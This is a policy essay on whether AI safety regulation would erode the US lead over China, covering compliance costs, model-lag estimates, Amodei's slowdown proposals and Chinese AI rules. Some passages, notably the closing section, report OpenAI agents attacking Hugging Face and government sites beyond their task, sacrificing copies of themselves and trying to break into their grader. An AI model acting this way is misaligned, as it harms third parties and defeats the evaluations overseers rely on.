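When Senator Cruz warns about "European-style regulations", he assumes that regulation explains why Europe has fallen behind in technology. Anu Bradford, a law professor who studies digital regulation, disputes this in a 2024 article, *The False Choice Between Digital Regulation and Innovation*. As Abiri summarises her case, European companies struggle to raise money in shallow and fragmented capital markets, bankruptcy law punishes founders who fail, immigration rules keep out talent, and inflexible labour markets make it hard to change course. She accepts that the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, imposes real costs, especially on smaller firms, but denies that it accounts for most of the gap with America.

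If Bradford is right, Europe's record is weak evidence that safety rules would make the United States lose its lead. But her argument doesn't show that the rules would have no effect. The United States has deep capital markets and attracts researchers from everywhere, so it lacks several of the obstacles she blames for Europe's lag, and regulation could matter relatively more there. The GDPR is also a poor match for frontier safety rules, because it applies to nearly every business that handles personal data, including very small ones, and restricts an input that many of them depend on. SB 53 applies to a handful of developers and doesn't restrict the data they train on.

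Supporters of regulation often claim that rules can make companies more competitive. This idea is called the Porter hypothesis, after the business scholar Michael Porter, who set it out with Claas van der Linde in 1995. They argued that a well-designed environmental rule pushes companies to innovate, and that the gains may cover part of the cost of compliance or even exceed it. For example, a manufacturer that has to cut its emissions may find a cheaper process while looking for a cleaner one.

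There is better evidence that rules can lead to innovation than that they leave the regulated companies better off. Antoine Dechezleprêtre and Misato Sato reviewed the empirical research on environmental rules in 2017 and concluded, in Abiri's summary, that the rules generally have small effects on competitiveness and can lead to innovation in cleaner technologies. That innovation does not necessarily leave the regulated companies better off than they would have been without the rules.

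How much of this applies to AI depends on the rule. A requirement to test for dangerous capabilities could lead to better testing methods, and a security requirement could lead to better protection against theft, both of which a developer may want anyway. A reporting requirement seems less likely to lead to inventions. The finding that rules have little effect on competitiveness is reassuring about costs, since frontier developers would also spend only a small part of their budgets on compliance. It is less reassuring about delays, because a manufacturer that takes an extra year to adapt to an emissions rule can recover, while in AI a year is longer than most estimates of the American lead over China.

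Abiri also points to Britain's "regulatory sandbox", in which financial start-ups try out new products under supervision. It shortened the average time to authorisation by 40 percent, and one study found that participating firms raised 15 percent more funding. But the time saving is measured against the regulator's ordinary process, not against having no regulator. The sandbox shows that a licensing system can be made quicker, which would matter if Congress created one for AI, but not that introducing licensing would speed up an unlicensed industry.

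### Small firms, overlapping laws and stricter rules

Critics of AI rules can accept all the estimates for large developers and still object that compliance has fixed costs, which fall hardest on small firms. The German member of the European Parliament Axel Voss (2022) gave the example of an average European small or mid-sized company with a turnover of €10 million and a profit of €1 million. A €400,000 quality management system would take 40 percent of its profit for a year. That figure is again the disputed maximum, and it is mostly a one-time expense. A later article in The Parliament Magazine, *€31bn cost on Europe's Innovators*, put the initial cost at €320,000 to €600,000 for a company of 50 people whose industrial AI tool counts as high-risk, with up to €150,000 a year after that.

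Banking offers a precedent. The Dodd-Frank Act, passed after the 2008 financial crisis to restrain Wall Street, raised costs across American banking by more than $50 billion a year, according to figures that Abiri accepts even though he argues against deregulation. Ninety percent of small banks reported higher compliance costs, and many stopped offering certain mortgages or credit lines. This is one of the few cases where the evidence includes projects that companies did not undertake.

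Frontier safety laws try to avoid the problem with thresholds. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, expects compliance to be a small fraction of development costs because only a few very rich companies can afford training runs above the threshold. He gives no estimate, but the reasoning is sound as long as the threshold stays near the frontier, which a fixed threshold does not. In December 2023, The Future Society counted no privately developed model above 10^26 operations, but companies have since passed that figure and come under the law. As chips become cheaper, smaller developers will pass it too, though SB 53's revenue test will still spare them most of the duties.

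A 50-person company that makes an industrial tool will not develop a more capable model before DeepSeek does, so its compliance costs have little effect on the race if winning means having the best model. Those costs matter a good deal if winning means that AI spreads quickly through the economy, because that depends on thousands of such companies.

Each estimate covers only one law, but companies have to comply with the whole patchwork. If five jurisdictions each required a separate team like the one in the worked example, the cost would rise to $40 million, or 8 percent of revenue for the smaller company and 0.06 percent for the larger. In practice, one team can do much of the work for all five because the laws require similar frameworks. But CSIS found that the laws differ in their definitions, scope and deadlines for reporting incidents, and each difference adds some work.

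The hardest objection to answer is that a law that costs developers little now may lead to more expensive requirements later. Lawyers writing in the National Law Review advise businesses that SB 53's definitions will probably expand. California legislators added mandatory outside evaluation to the bill in July 2025 and then removed it, and they could bring it back. A critic who expects this can reasonably oppose a law that costs almost nothing today, but has to show that passing it makes a stricter version more likely. Passing it could also make a stricter version less likely by reducing the pressure for one.

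Stricter rules could be expensive. In the worked example, a four-week suspension of the larger company's new model under the FRONTIER Act would cost the company $500 million, as much as it would spend on compliance staff in 62 years.

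## Whether slowing down alone would hand China the lead

Publishing a safety framework may take a developer almost no time, but some people want rules meant to slow AI development. Opponents of such rules argue that whoever slows down alone hands the lead to the other side, which is known as the unilateral restraint objection. President Trump gave a short version of it in September 2026, when a reporter in Ireland asked him whether the industry should slow down. *Trump downplays the need to check AI development* (Superville and Tang, 2026) reports that he said the United States was ahead of China and that he wanted to keep it that way "because whoever wins AI wins".

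The objection assumes that China would not slow down too, and that the delay would be long enough to matter. Testing it requires knowing the length of the American lead and the share of an American slowdown that Chinese developers would escape. Estimates exist for both, but those for the second are much less reliable.

### How far behind Chinese models are

The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, or CAISI (2026), tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026 and concluded that it was about 8 months behind the American frontier. CAISI adapted its method from school examinations. When many students answer many questions, the pattern of right and wrong answers shows both how able each student is and how hard each question is. CAISI treated AI models as the students and assumed that a model's chance of solving a task is

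*p* = σ(θ − δ),

where θ is the model's ability, δ is the task's difficulty, and σ converts the difference into a probability, which is one half when the two are equal. CAISI fitted this equation to the results of 35 models on 16 benchmarks. DeepSeek V4 performed about as well as OpenAI's GPT-5, which was then 8 months old. GPT-5.5, the strongest American model in the comparison, was far ahead. On CAISI's scale, its odds of solving a given task were about twelve times DeepSeek's.

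DeepSeek's technical paper gives a shorter estimate, putting V4 about 3 to 6 months behind, according to the Council on Foreign Relations. The choice of tests explains much of the difference. CAISI found that V4 and GPT-5.5 both scored 96 percent on one set of competition maths problems, but V4 did much worse on tests that did not appear in DeepSeek's report. It scored 44 percent to GPT-5.5's 78 percent on translating software between programming languages, and 32 percent to 71 percent on cybersecurity challenges.

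CAISI's figure deserves more weight than DeepSeek's, although CAISI's method is open to criticism. CAISI built both of those tests itself, and outsiders cannot rerun the first because it is private. CAISI also weighted five fields equally, and a different weighting would give a different lag, since V4 is nearly level in maths and far behind in cybersecurity. But keeping the first test private stops developers from training their models on it, and CAISI committed to its set of tests in advance instead of picking them by their results.

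Other estimates are similar. The research group Epoch AI finds that Chinese models lag American ones by about seven months on average, according to ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* Epoch dates each model by its public release. ChinaTalk would add two months to the American lead, because OpenAI and Anthropic often use their best models internally for months before release, while Chinese developers tend to rush theirs out. A joint assessment by the US and British governments put Moonshot's Kimi K3 about six months behind in cyber capabilities, as Chris McGuire says in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Latest in U.S.-China AI Competition*. Moonshot claimed that the model had matched the best American ones.

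These results are compatible with the chatbot ranking Abiri cites, which showed the two countries almost level by early 2025. That ranking measures which answers people prefer, and users can like two models about equally even when one is much better at difficult work.

It is less clear whether the lead is growing. McGuire thought in April that it might be, because American companies increasingly use AI to build their next models. Kimi K3 came out after that, and Aqib Zakaria said in ChinaTalk's *Kimi and Xi* that the United States had been pulling further ahead in the preceding months, but that the new model had made everyone in American AI "a little bit afraid".

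### The arithmetic of a slowdown

Suppose American developers lead China by eight months. If a rule delays them once, by a month, and China carries on as before, they still lead by seven months. A lasting slowdown keeps shrinking the lead. Developers who work at 90 percent of their former speed lose a tenth of a month of their lead every month, so it lasts 80 months. At half speed, it lasts 16 months.

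This assumes that Chinese developers keep up their own pace whatever the Americans do. If they slow down as well, the lead lasts for

*L* / (*f* × *s*) months,

where *L* is the lead, *f* is the fraction by which American developers slow down, and *s* is the share of that slowdown which China escapes.

| Lasting American slowdown | Lead lasts if China does not slow down (*s* = 1) | Lead lasts if China slows half as much (*s* = ½) |
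|---|---|---|
| 10% | 80 months | 160 months |
| 25% | 32 months | 64 months |
| 50% | 16 months | 32 months |

Even in the less favourable column, a 10 percent slowdown takes more than six years to use up the lead. By then, chips, talent and electricity would probably have affected who was ahead more than the rule had. The objection is much stronger against proposals to halve the speed of development or stop it altogether. A complete stop uses up the lead in 8 months if China does not slow down too.

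### How much China's progress depends on America's

ChinaTalk's analyst compares Chinese developers to cyclists who save energy by riding close behind the leader. Distillation is one way to do this. Chinese companies can also wait a few months and buy training data, or the practice environments where models learn tasks, at a fraction of what American companies paid. They can read about techniques that American researchers have already shown to work, or steal secrets. *The Gala, the Suburbs, and the “Months Behind” Myth in LLM Labs* argues that a lag of some months can come from late access to data rather than weaker research.

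Knowing that something is possible also helps others reproduce it. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* reports that a small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's program for predicting protein shapes, within seven months of its release, using limited public information.

The Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank, has tried to estimate how much distillation helps Chinese developers catch up. According to ChinaTalk's account of its reasoning, the top American developers have roughly 16 times as much computing power as the Chinese ones, which on past trends should give them a lead of about 13 months. IFP estimates that distillation shortens that lead by about 6.5 months. The evidence is thin, and IFP had to rely partly on experiments that DeepSeek published with its R1 model. Still, the remaining lead of about 6.5 months is fairly close to the measured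 lead of seven or eight months.

The effect of a slowdown on the lead then depends on how the rule works. Some proposals restrict inputs to development, such as computing power. These would shorten the lead by less than one might expect, because each further step in capability takes several times more computing power than the last. A factor of sixteen is four doublings, so if every doubling counts equally, each is worth a little over three months. A rule that took away half of the American developers' computing power would therefore shorten their 13-month lead by about three months, and the loss would not grow as long as their computing power kept growing as fast as China's. ChinaTalk's analyst concludes that such restrictions would use up a chunk of the lead but probably not all of it.

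Other proposals would make developers hold finished models back for testing. If American companies waited an extra six months, Chinese companies would lose about six months' worth of new models to learn from, and the real gap might hardly change. The gap Epoch measures would still shrink, because Epoch counts from public release. *America First* similarly argues that slower American releases would probably slow open models elsewhere, but calls this speculation.

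The share *s* is unlikely to stay constant. Chinese developers could keep learning from the American models already on the market, so at first they might barely slow down. They would slow down more as they caught up and had less left to copy. To pass the American developers, they would have to make advances of their own, because copying can only bring them level.

American companies are also trying to stop distillation. Anthropic says early evidence suggests that its defences have cut the data harvested by distillers by 90 to 99 percent, though it expects attackers to find ways round them. Defences are harder to build for coding, where customers can see much of what a model does even if the company hides its reasoning. Effective defences would lengthen America's lead, but they would also make China's progress depend less on America's, so the lead would shrink faster in any later American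 slowdown.

### The dispute of September 2026

At the end of July 2026, employees of AI companies published an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier", which asked governments to control the pace of frontier development. Noahpinion's *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* summarizes an assessment of the letter's claims. According to the assessment, there was evidence of rapid progress towards AI that does AI research by itself, but it was less clear how much this would speed up capabilities or how severe the risks would be. It concluded that this was enough reason to prepare, but not yet to slow down.

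Dario Amodei went further on September 12, writing in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) that companies must slow the rate at which they improve their models. Three years earlier, he had warned Congress that an American pause would only strengthen adversaries. He explained that slowing down had made little sense in 2023 because the models of the time were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers of later ones. But AI had since begun to speed up its own development, he argued, and in the summer of 2026 a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked the AI platform Hugging Face without anyone asking them to.

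Amodei's plan has three steps. Companies would give outside evaluators the kind of access that employees have. Developers in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with help from their governments where competition law is an obstacle. Finally, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. Amodei hoped to gain "an extra year or two" to make models safe before they become critically dangerous, but he did not propose to halt training.

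If American developers lost a year and China lost nothing, the measured 8-month lead would become a 4-month deficit. After two years, the deficit would be 16 months. Amodei recognises that the size of the American lead limits how far democracies can slow down by themselves, according to Kumari's *AI slow down* (2026). In a CBS interview, he called the possibility that China would refuse to slow down the hardest dilemma, according to Infobae's *CEO de Anthropic culpó a China de ser el “dilema más difícil”* (2026).

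His answer is to slow China down by other means. He asked Washington not to sell powerful chips or chipmaking equipment to China, and to crack down on smuggling and on Chinese companies' remote use of data centres abroad. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* adds that he wanted better protection against the theft and distillation of models. These measures would have to lengthen the lead considerably for the plan to yield a year or two without China's agreement. McGuire believes that closing every loophole could make the lead "measured in years, not months". That forecast depends on stricter enforcement than the United States has achieved so far. American officials say that DeepSeek trained V4 on smuggled Nvidia chips.

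Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk publicly agreed with Amodei, but Trump did not. Besides his remarks in Ireland, he wrote on social media that there was a "sick conspiracy" against AI and data centres and that China would gain most from an American slowdown. NDTV Profit's *'Traitors, Beware'* reported that Vice President Vance was milder and acknowledged that the technology carries risks. Leavy's (2026) *Anthropic’s AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*, in the British magazine UnHerd, sided with Trump. Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* argued instead that China was too far behind for a slowdown to threaten Western dominance.

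Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, objected on different grounds. He agreed that competition for customers and investors was making AI more dangerous, but questioned whether the industry should regulate itself. He noted that Anthropic was winning the commercial race while preparing to sell its shares to the public. His criticism applies more to voluntary promises than to legislation.

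Beijing's response was hostile. The commerce ministry took the essay as more evidence that the United States wanted "technological hegemony" (Stan, 2026, *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*). Xiang Ligang, a Chinese technology commentator, complained that Amodei accepted the need for China's cooperation while openly trying to widen the American lead. The complaint has some merit, because the last step of the plan needs China's consent and the chip controls are designed to hold China back in the meantime. A longer lead might make Beijing more willing to bargain, but its first reaction showed no sign of that.

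Xi Jinping visited the White House later the same month, and the United States announced a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents and steps to encourage further cooperation. The hotline may help contain an accident, but it does not commit either country to slow down.

### Anthropic's delays

On November 30, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposed legislation that would, among other things, make a company wait 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more capable model to improve later ones, and let the government block dangerous models. Amodei rejected an outright pause because "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first". *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarizes his reply to the objection about China: the United States has other ways to restrain China and is far enough ahead to take reasonable precautions. Amodei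 also backed three bills to tighten controls on chips.

Amodei treats part of the lead as something the country can give up. Lifland (2026) tried to estimate how much a slowdown would use up in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*. His group, the AI Futures Project, models how AI might automate its own development. In its median projection, the 60-to-90-day wait delays full automation of AI research by about 2 months and automation of nearly all white-collar work by 3.5 to 5 months. If the wait didn't delay China at all, the 2-month delay would use up a quarter of an 8-month lead, and the longer delay about half. Lifland stresses that both estimates are highly uncertain.

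He doubts that so short a delay would be enough. He thinks getting the risk very low takes many years, far longer than any American lead, so the country should pause and try to negotiate a slowdown with China. If the negotiations failed, he would have it resume as slowly as it could without losing. Lifland and Trump agree that the lead is too short for a long slowdown, but they disagree about whether the country needs one. If a few months of extra safety work would prevent the worst outcomes, the lead is long enough to allow it.

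Anthropic had meanwhile slowed down a little on its own. It postponed the first stage of training for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve security and the model's alignment with human intentions. It also promised to wait 14 days before using a new frontier model in research on more capable ones. Amodei called the six weeks "very substantial" in a race in which American developers are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). In Lifland's model, however, dangerous capabilities arrive only 2 or 3 days later, because Anthropic's research continues in the meantime. He thinks this is a slight underestimate.

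Outsiders cannot verify the postponement. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that only Anthropic knew the original date and only Anthropic decides when the work is good enough to resume. The blog still accepts that there was some delay, because Anthropic's share prospectus had already disclosed one of more than a month, and a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk. The prospectus also warned that safety measures "could slow our capability gains relative to competitors".

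In an earlier case, Anthropic held back a finished model, Mythos, from February to June 2026. Amodei wrote in October that the company had probably lost "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead" as a result. Neither case shows what would happen to the American lead over China if every American developer slowed down, because in both, one company waited while its American competitors carried on. Google, for example, released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and November 18, and said the last ranked first on an index of coding agents.

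### The race between American companies

As those releases suggest, a frontier developer that slows down alone has more to fear, at first, from other American companies than from Chinese ones. Amodei says American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. The national lead is the gap between the best Chinese model and the best American one, whichever company makes it. If the leading American company stopped work altogether and the second was two months behind, the country would lose at most two months of its lead.

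The unilateral restraint objection is weaker when a company uses it to explain why it cannot slow down by itself. The company's commercial worry is real, but a law that slowed every American developer equally would largely remove it without any help from China. But such a law would put the whole national lead at risk, which one company's restraint does not. The companies would also lose some revenue, though ChinaTalk's analyst doubts that much of it would go to China.

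Some critics, including the Cambridge researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh in *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025), argue that China may not be racing to AGI. The Chinese targets that Froman cites fit this view, since they are about spreading AI through the economy. But the erosion premise doesn't require China to want AGI. Chinese developers who only want better and cheaper models would still catch up if American developers stopped improving theirs for long enough.

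Chinese developers also feel pressure from one another. In a September 2026 blog post, translated in *How Chinese AI Radicalizes* (Zhang, 2026), DeepSeek researcher Liu Shengyu wrote that he expected AI to match him within a year at his speciality, writing the low-level code that runs models efficiently on chips. He saw no point in holding back, because other companies' models would improve and end his career anyway. "I have no choice but to join the cruel arms race, too," he wrote. He added that he especially did not want Anthropic to control the most advanced AI. His reasoning applies the unilateral restraint objection to a single employee, and it suggests that Chinese developers would not slow down merely because American developers did so first.

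China's aims matter more to the prospects for an agreement, because a government that is not set on reaching AGI first would give up less by agreeing to limits on the most dangerous research. But in September, China's foreign ministry responded to the calls for restraint by warning against "fearmongering" and urging countries to develop AI openly.

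## China's own AI rules as evidence in Western debates

A Chinese company has to assess a chatbot's security and file it with the government before offering it to the public, while a developer under California's SB 53 can release a model without anyone's permission. The Chinese requirement contradicts David Sacks's answer of "Obviously not" when he asked whether China would burden its AI companies as Washington had burdened American ones.

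The erosion premise assumes that China would not slow down when America does. Whether China's own AI rules count against this premise depends on how much they delay Chinese developers and whether Beijing would tighten them if Washington tightened its own.

### What a Chinese developer has to do

China has no general AI law, though its planning agency said in July 2026 that it would speed up work on one, according to *人工智能月刊* (2026), a monthly digest from the Beijing law firm Merits & Tree. The country has separate rules for recommendation algorithms, synthetic media and, since August 2023, generative AI. The Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, led the writing of these rules.

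A company that wants to launch a chatbot in China must file with the regulator if the service could sway public opinion or mobilise people, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Cyberspace Administration issued filing information for generative AI services* (2026). The test is broad enough to cover writing and image tools such as Apple Intelligence, which Apple registered for iPhones in July 2026 and for tablets and laptops in November, according to *Apple Intelligence AI service registers with Chinese regulator* (2026).

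The company then enters its algorithm in a government registry and carries out its own security assessment. TC260, China's main cybersecurity standards committee, has published requirements for generative AI, and *US-China perspectives on extreme AI risks and global governance* (Wasil and Durgin, 2024) includes parts of them in English. The main risks in the requirements include content that violates "core socialist values", for example by inciting people to overthrow the socialist system. The company also has to monitor what users type and suspend anyone who enters three illegal or "unhealthy" prompts in a row or five in a day.

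Finally, the company files through the local cyberspace authority and waits. A company only needs to register its product locally if the product runs on a model that someone else has already filed. By the end of October 2026, 1,245 services had completed the national filing and 955 applications the local registration, according to ABC Color's *China eleva a 1.245 los servicios de IA generativa registrados* (2026). The pace has picked up, from 48 new services in January and February to 133 in September and October.

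The best available measure of delay comes from Beijing's city government, which said in February that it had cut the average filing time to two months (GMT8 Press, *The average duration of filing has been reduced to 2 months*, 2026). Amodei's proposal for American companies includes a wait of about the same length, but it would limit their internal use of new models. China's filing requirement applies to services for the public, so a developer can use its new model internally and start training the next one while it waits. The developer reaches Chinese customers two months later but loses perhaps very little research time.

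Other duties apply after launch. Since September 2025, companies have had to mark AI-generated content with a visible label and a hidden one in the file's metadata. Mondaq's *2025年中国人工智能治理的关键进展*, a legal review of the year, notes that the EU and California have passed similar requirements. This duty therefore probably gives neither side much of an advantage. Most network operators must also report larger cybersecurity incidents to the provincial regulator within four hours.

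In October 2025, China added an article on AI to its Cybersecurity Law. The article promises support for AI development and attention to ethics and risk monitoring, but *AI Safety in China #23* reports that it creates no new binding duties for developers. Concordia AI, a Beijing AI safety organisation, publishes the newsletter, which is among the most detailed English sources on Chinese policy.

The rules on human-like AI services, in force since July 15, 2026, bar providers from designing artificial companions to replace real relationships or foster dependence, and from exploiting a user's illness or age to make them spend money. *China's Draft Regulations On Human-Like AI* (Picozza, 2026) says the December 2025 draft would have let minors use emotional companions with a guardian's consent. Concordia AI's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats* reports that the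 final version bans AI partners for minors but drops some duties that companies would have struggled to implement.

### Enforcement

The regulator enforces these rules largely through campaigns. In the first phase of a campaign that began in April 2026, it took action against more than 14,000 websites, apps, agents and other AI products and removed over six million pieces of content, according to official figures in Merits & Tree's digest. Its targets included unfiled models, weak content filters and missing labels. The figures show active enforcement, but not what share of violations the regulator catches.

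Mondaq found that local penalties mostly concern forbidden content and failure to file. In June 2025, for example, Shanghai's regulator summoned the company behind Zhumengdao, a chatbot app whose virtual characters had produced vulgar material.

It is hard to tell whether officials enforce the rules less strictly against the most important developers. Merits & Tree's account of the 2026 campaign mentions Alibaba, Zhipu and DeepSeek only as companies that improved their safeguards. That could reflect leniency, or these companies may comply better than small app makers because they have more staff and more to lose.

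### How much concerns catastrophic risk

Very little of China's binding AI law deals with the catastrophic dangers that SB 53 addresses. Under the TC260 requirements, providers should be cautious with models that can deceive humans, copy themselves or modify themselves. That sentence contains no test or threshold, although the same document specifies how many bad prompts should get a user suspended.

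| | China | California's SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Who has the main duties | Providers of public services that could sway opinion | Developers above 10^26 operations and $500 million in revenue |
| Before release | Security assessment and filing, about two months in Beijing | Published risk summary, no approval |
| Political content | Detailed restrictions | No restrictions |
| Incident reports | Four hours for larger cybersecurity incidents | 15 days for critical safety incidents, 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent |
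| Catastrophic risk | General caution and voluntary frameworks | Binding duty to publish and follow a safety framework |

TC260's AI Safety Governance Framework covers catastrophic risk in more detail, but companies don't have to follow it. Version 2.0, published in September 2025, refined the classification of risks and introduced principles for grading them, according to SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0*. The Carnegie Endowment considers Version 2.0 a comprehensive account of how Chinese technical experts and policy advisers understand AI risks, including misuse of open models and loss of control. Version 3.0 followed a year later.

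China's leaders have also begun to mention loss of control. Xi Jinping did so in a public speech on AI in July 2026, apparently for the first time. DigiChina's *Forum* doubts that he meant what Western safety researchers mean by it. The Chinese word *anquan* covers both safety and security, so an official who promises "AI safety" may have cybersecurity or political control in mind. According to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24*, a major state-affiliated think tank did discuss loss of control in the researchers' sense, but gave it medium-to-low priority because it seemed unlikely in the near term.

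Many Chinese developers have made voluntary safety promises, with limited results. AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* reports that none of the Chinese companies that signed the 2024 Seoul commitments had fulfilled them by late 2025, though compliance was patchy worldwide. DeepSeek did not join the second round of a separate set of Chinese commitments. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #26* reports that thirteen companies signed another set, on the safety of AI agents, in February 2026.

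Testing is similarly uneven. The state-backed Shanghai AI Lab has published its own strategy for reducing frontier risks, along with test results. But when the think tank that gave loss of control a low priority tested coding models, it found that most lacked sufficient safeguards against misuse for cyberattacks. *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (Graylin, Triolo and colleagues, 2026) describes laboratories that treat safety mainly as compliance, and a chip shortage that limits safety testing.

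China's closest thing to a binding rule for the most capable models is a draft from October 2026 that would restrict their export. It covers the core technology of models that rank among the world's top ten, or that both have at least two trillion parameters and were trained on sensitive data. The commerce ministry said it wanted to prevent misuse and keep AI under human control, according to The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026). Companies already have to register such exports while the draft is under discussion, which ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) calls unprecedented. The draft would not cover open-source technology that is already public, and it promises easy licensing for other open-source exports. It would also do little to make models safer for users in China.

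### The same facts on both sides

Supporters of safety rules use China's record to argue that a country can regulate AI and still compete. Abiri, for example, cites Chinese regulation as one reason to doubt that rules hold developers back. The political scientist Rendall and two co-authors make a related argument from China's apparent aims. They write in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) that "China does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence", and they want the United States to make AI safer, both unilaterally and through cooperation.

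The timing of Chinese releases gives the first argument some support. Moonshot released Kimi K3 two days after the human-like AI rules took effect, in a year when the regulator was disciplining thousands of products. But most of those products were very different from Kimi K3, and rules on artificial companions place little burden on a company whose model mainly writes code.

Opponents can answer that Chinese rules serve censorship. They could cite *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025), in which China Media Project, a research group that studies Chinese media, describes key aspects of the Chinese state's view of AI safety as "fundamentally unsafe by the standards of freer societies". The group was warning Western scientists not to overlook such differences when they seek common ground with China, and was not arguing against Western regulation. Sacks's "Obviously not" is the clearer example of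 an opponent using China's supposed freedom from rules to argue against an American rule.

Chinese officials also appear to adjust regulation to suit growth. Beijing gives companies one-to-one help with filing, and Wuhan has proposed subsidising the tokens that AI agents consume. Abiri cites the legal scholar Angela Huyue Zhang, who argues that China used its crackdown on internet platforms to push technology companies towards fields such as AI. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that in August 2026, while some American developers were delaying releases over security risks, Chinese developers were tuning their open models to be better at hacking.

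But growth does not always take priority. The Straits Times expects the export restrictions to hamper Chinese developers, who have gained users around the world by giving their models away. Z.ai, which Axios describes as among the companies pressing ahead with cyber capabilities, also released its GLM-5.3 model in stages, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China*.

The censorship objection matters less to the race than opponents suggest. Spending two months proving that a chatbot will not criticise the Communist Party delays its release as much as spending two months testing whether it will help with biological weapons. The purpose of the rules does matter to whether China would match an American safety law, because a government's long record of controlling speech is no reason to expect that it would.

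### What the comparison can prove

The American lead of seven or eight months already reflects whatever delay China's rules cause. If Congress passes an audit law that sets American developers back by two weeks, and Beijing changes nothing, the United States loses two weeks of its lead, whether Chinese companies wait two months to release a chatbot or don't wait at all. In the earlier formula, *s*, the share of the new delay that China escapes, is still 1.

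China's existing rules therefore refute the claim that American companies compete with an unregulated rival, but they do not refute the erosion premise. To weaken that premise, supporters of an American rule would need evidence that Beijing would respond with a similar one. China could probably adopt one quickly. Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI points out in *AI Policy in China* that regulators could use the algorithm registry and the security self-assessments to address frontier risks if they became concerned about them. So far they have mostly written voluntary guidance on these risks.

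China's record might still help supporters challenge the drag premise, by showing that developers can make rapid progress under regulation. But Chinese developers also have far fewer chips, so an opponent could blame the rules for part of China's lag, while a supporter could say that the lag would be the same without them. By the Institute for Progress's estimate, the gap in computing power would explain more than the whole lag by itself, but the estimate is much too rough to rule out that regulation delays Chinese developers by several weeks.

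A more direct test would compare when each Chinese model was ready with when it completed its filing, but the regulator publishes only the filing date. Even with both dates, Congress would learn little about the burden of the FRONTIER Act, because checking a chatbot for forbidden opinions differs from testing whether a model can help build a weapon.

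## Whether weaker rules make a country more secure

An American safety rule could shorten the lead over China and still leave the United States more secure. According to the balance premise, it would not, because losing the lead would do more harm than the rule would prevent. Testing this premise means comparing the harm from China having the world's best AI with the harm from a severe AI accident, and neither has happened.

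### The case for protecting the lead

Trump officials describe the danger of a Chinese lead briefly. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that "nothing else would matter" if China led, as quoted in The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI’s speed?*. In Ireland in September 2026, Trump argued that winning the race would itself help address AI's risks, according to ChinaTechNews' *US Must Beat China In AI Race, Regulation Can Wait* (2026). He accepted the need for some regulation, without saying what kind, but complained that critics were "bringing up things that won't happen".

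Anthropic makes the case in much more detail. The Chinese army already buys commercial AI, including DeepSeek models that coordinate swarms of unmanned vehicles. When a new model improves at choosing targets or finding software flaws, Anthropic expects the government that controls it to be able to field that ability within weeks. Anthropic's own Mythos Preview, for example, can find software flaws and chain them into an attack. If a Chinese developer had built such a model first, Beijing could have used it against critical American infrastructure. A lead also helps defenders. The makers of the Firefox browser used Mythos to fix more security bugs in one month than in all of 2025.

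Anthropic's second worry is repression, because dictatorships have always needed people to watch and punish other people, and AI could remove that limit. The company also expects the leader in AI to pull ahead in chips, biotechnology and advanced materials, because AI speeds up research in all of them.

A lead may also make AI itself safer. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued this in *The free world must prevail*, a 2024 essay from *Situational Awareness* that also predicted a decisive military advantage for whoever builds superintelligence. He thought the risks would be greatest in a tight race, with both sides abandoning caution, and that a country well ahead could give up part of its lead to work on alignment. Anthropic adds that only 3 of 13 top Chinese developers had published any safety evaluations by 2025. If developers like these took the lead, an American safety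 rule might only move a catastrophe to another country.

All this supports having a lead, but a lead doesn't make a country safer if the country may never slow down and give some of it up. Amodei shares most of the officials' fears about China and still wants binding rules. In September he wrote that not building AI could leave it to authoritarian powers, while building it too fast was reckless. The size of the Chinese threat therefore can't by itself settle whether weaker rules make a country more secure.

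The threat is also hard to measure. Bauschard agrees that the United States cannot simply stop, but he calls Amodei's claim about the danger of a Chinese lead "more asserted than demonstrated". He also asks how Beijing would react if America gained an overwhelming advantage. The evidence is strongest for hacking and surveillance, which by Anthropic's account China already carries out with AI. China does this while trailing the United States in AI, so an American lead may limit these harms without preventing them.

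### Accidents, theft and distrust

The country with the most capable AI is likely to be the first to discover how such AI fails. The best-documented case is the attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face in July 2026. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, investigated it. According to The New Indian Express' summary, the agents attacked computers that had nothing to do with their task, sacrificed copies of themselves so the group could succeed, and tried to break into the program grading them. Hugging Face is an American company, and the Associated Press reported that OpenAI's agents had also probed US government sites that summer.

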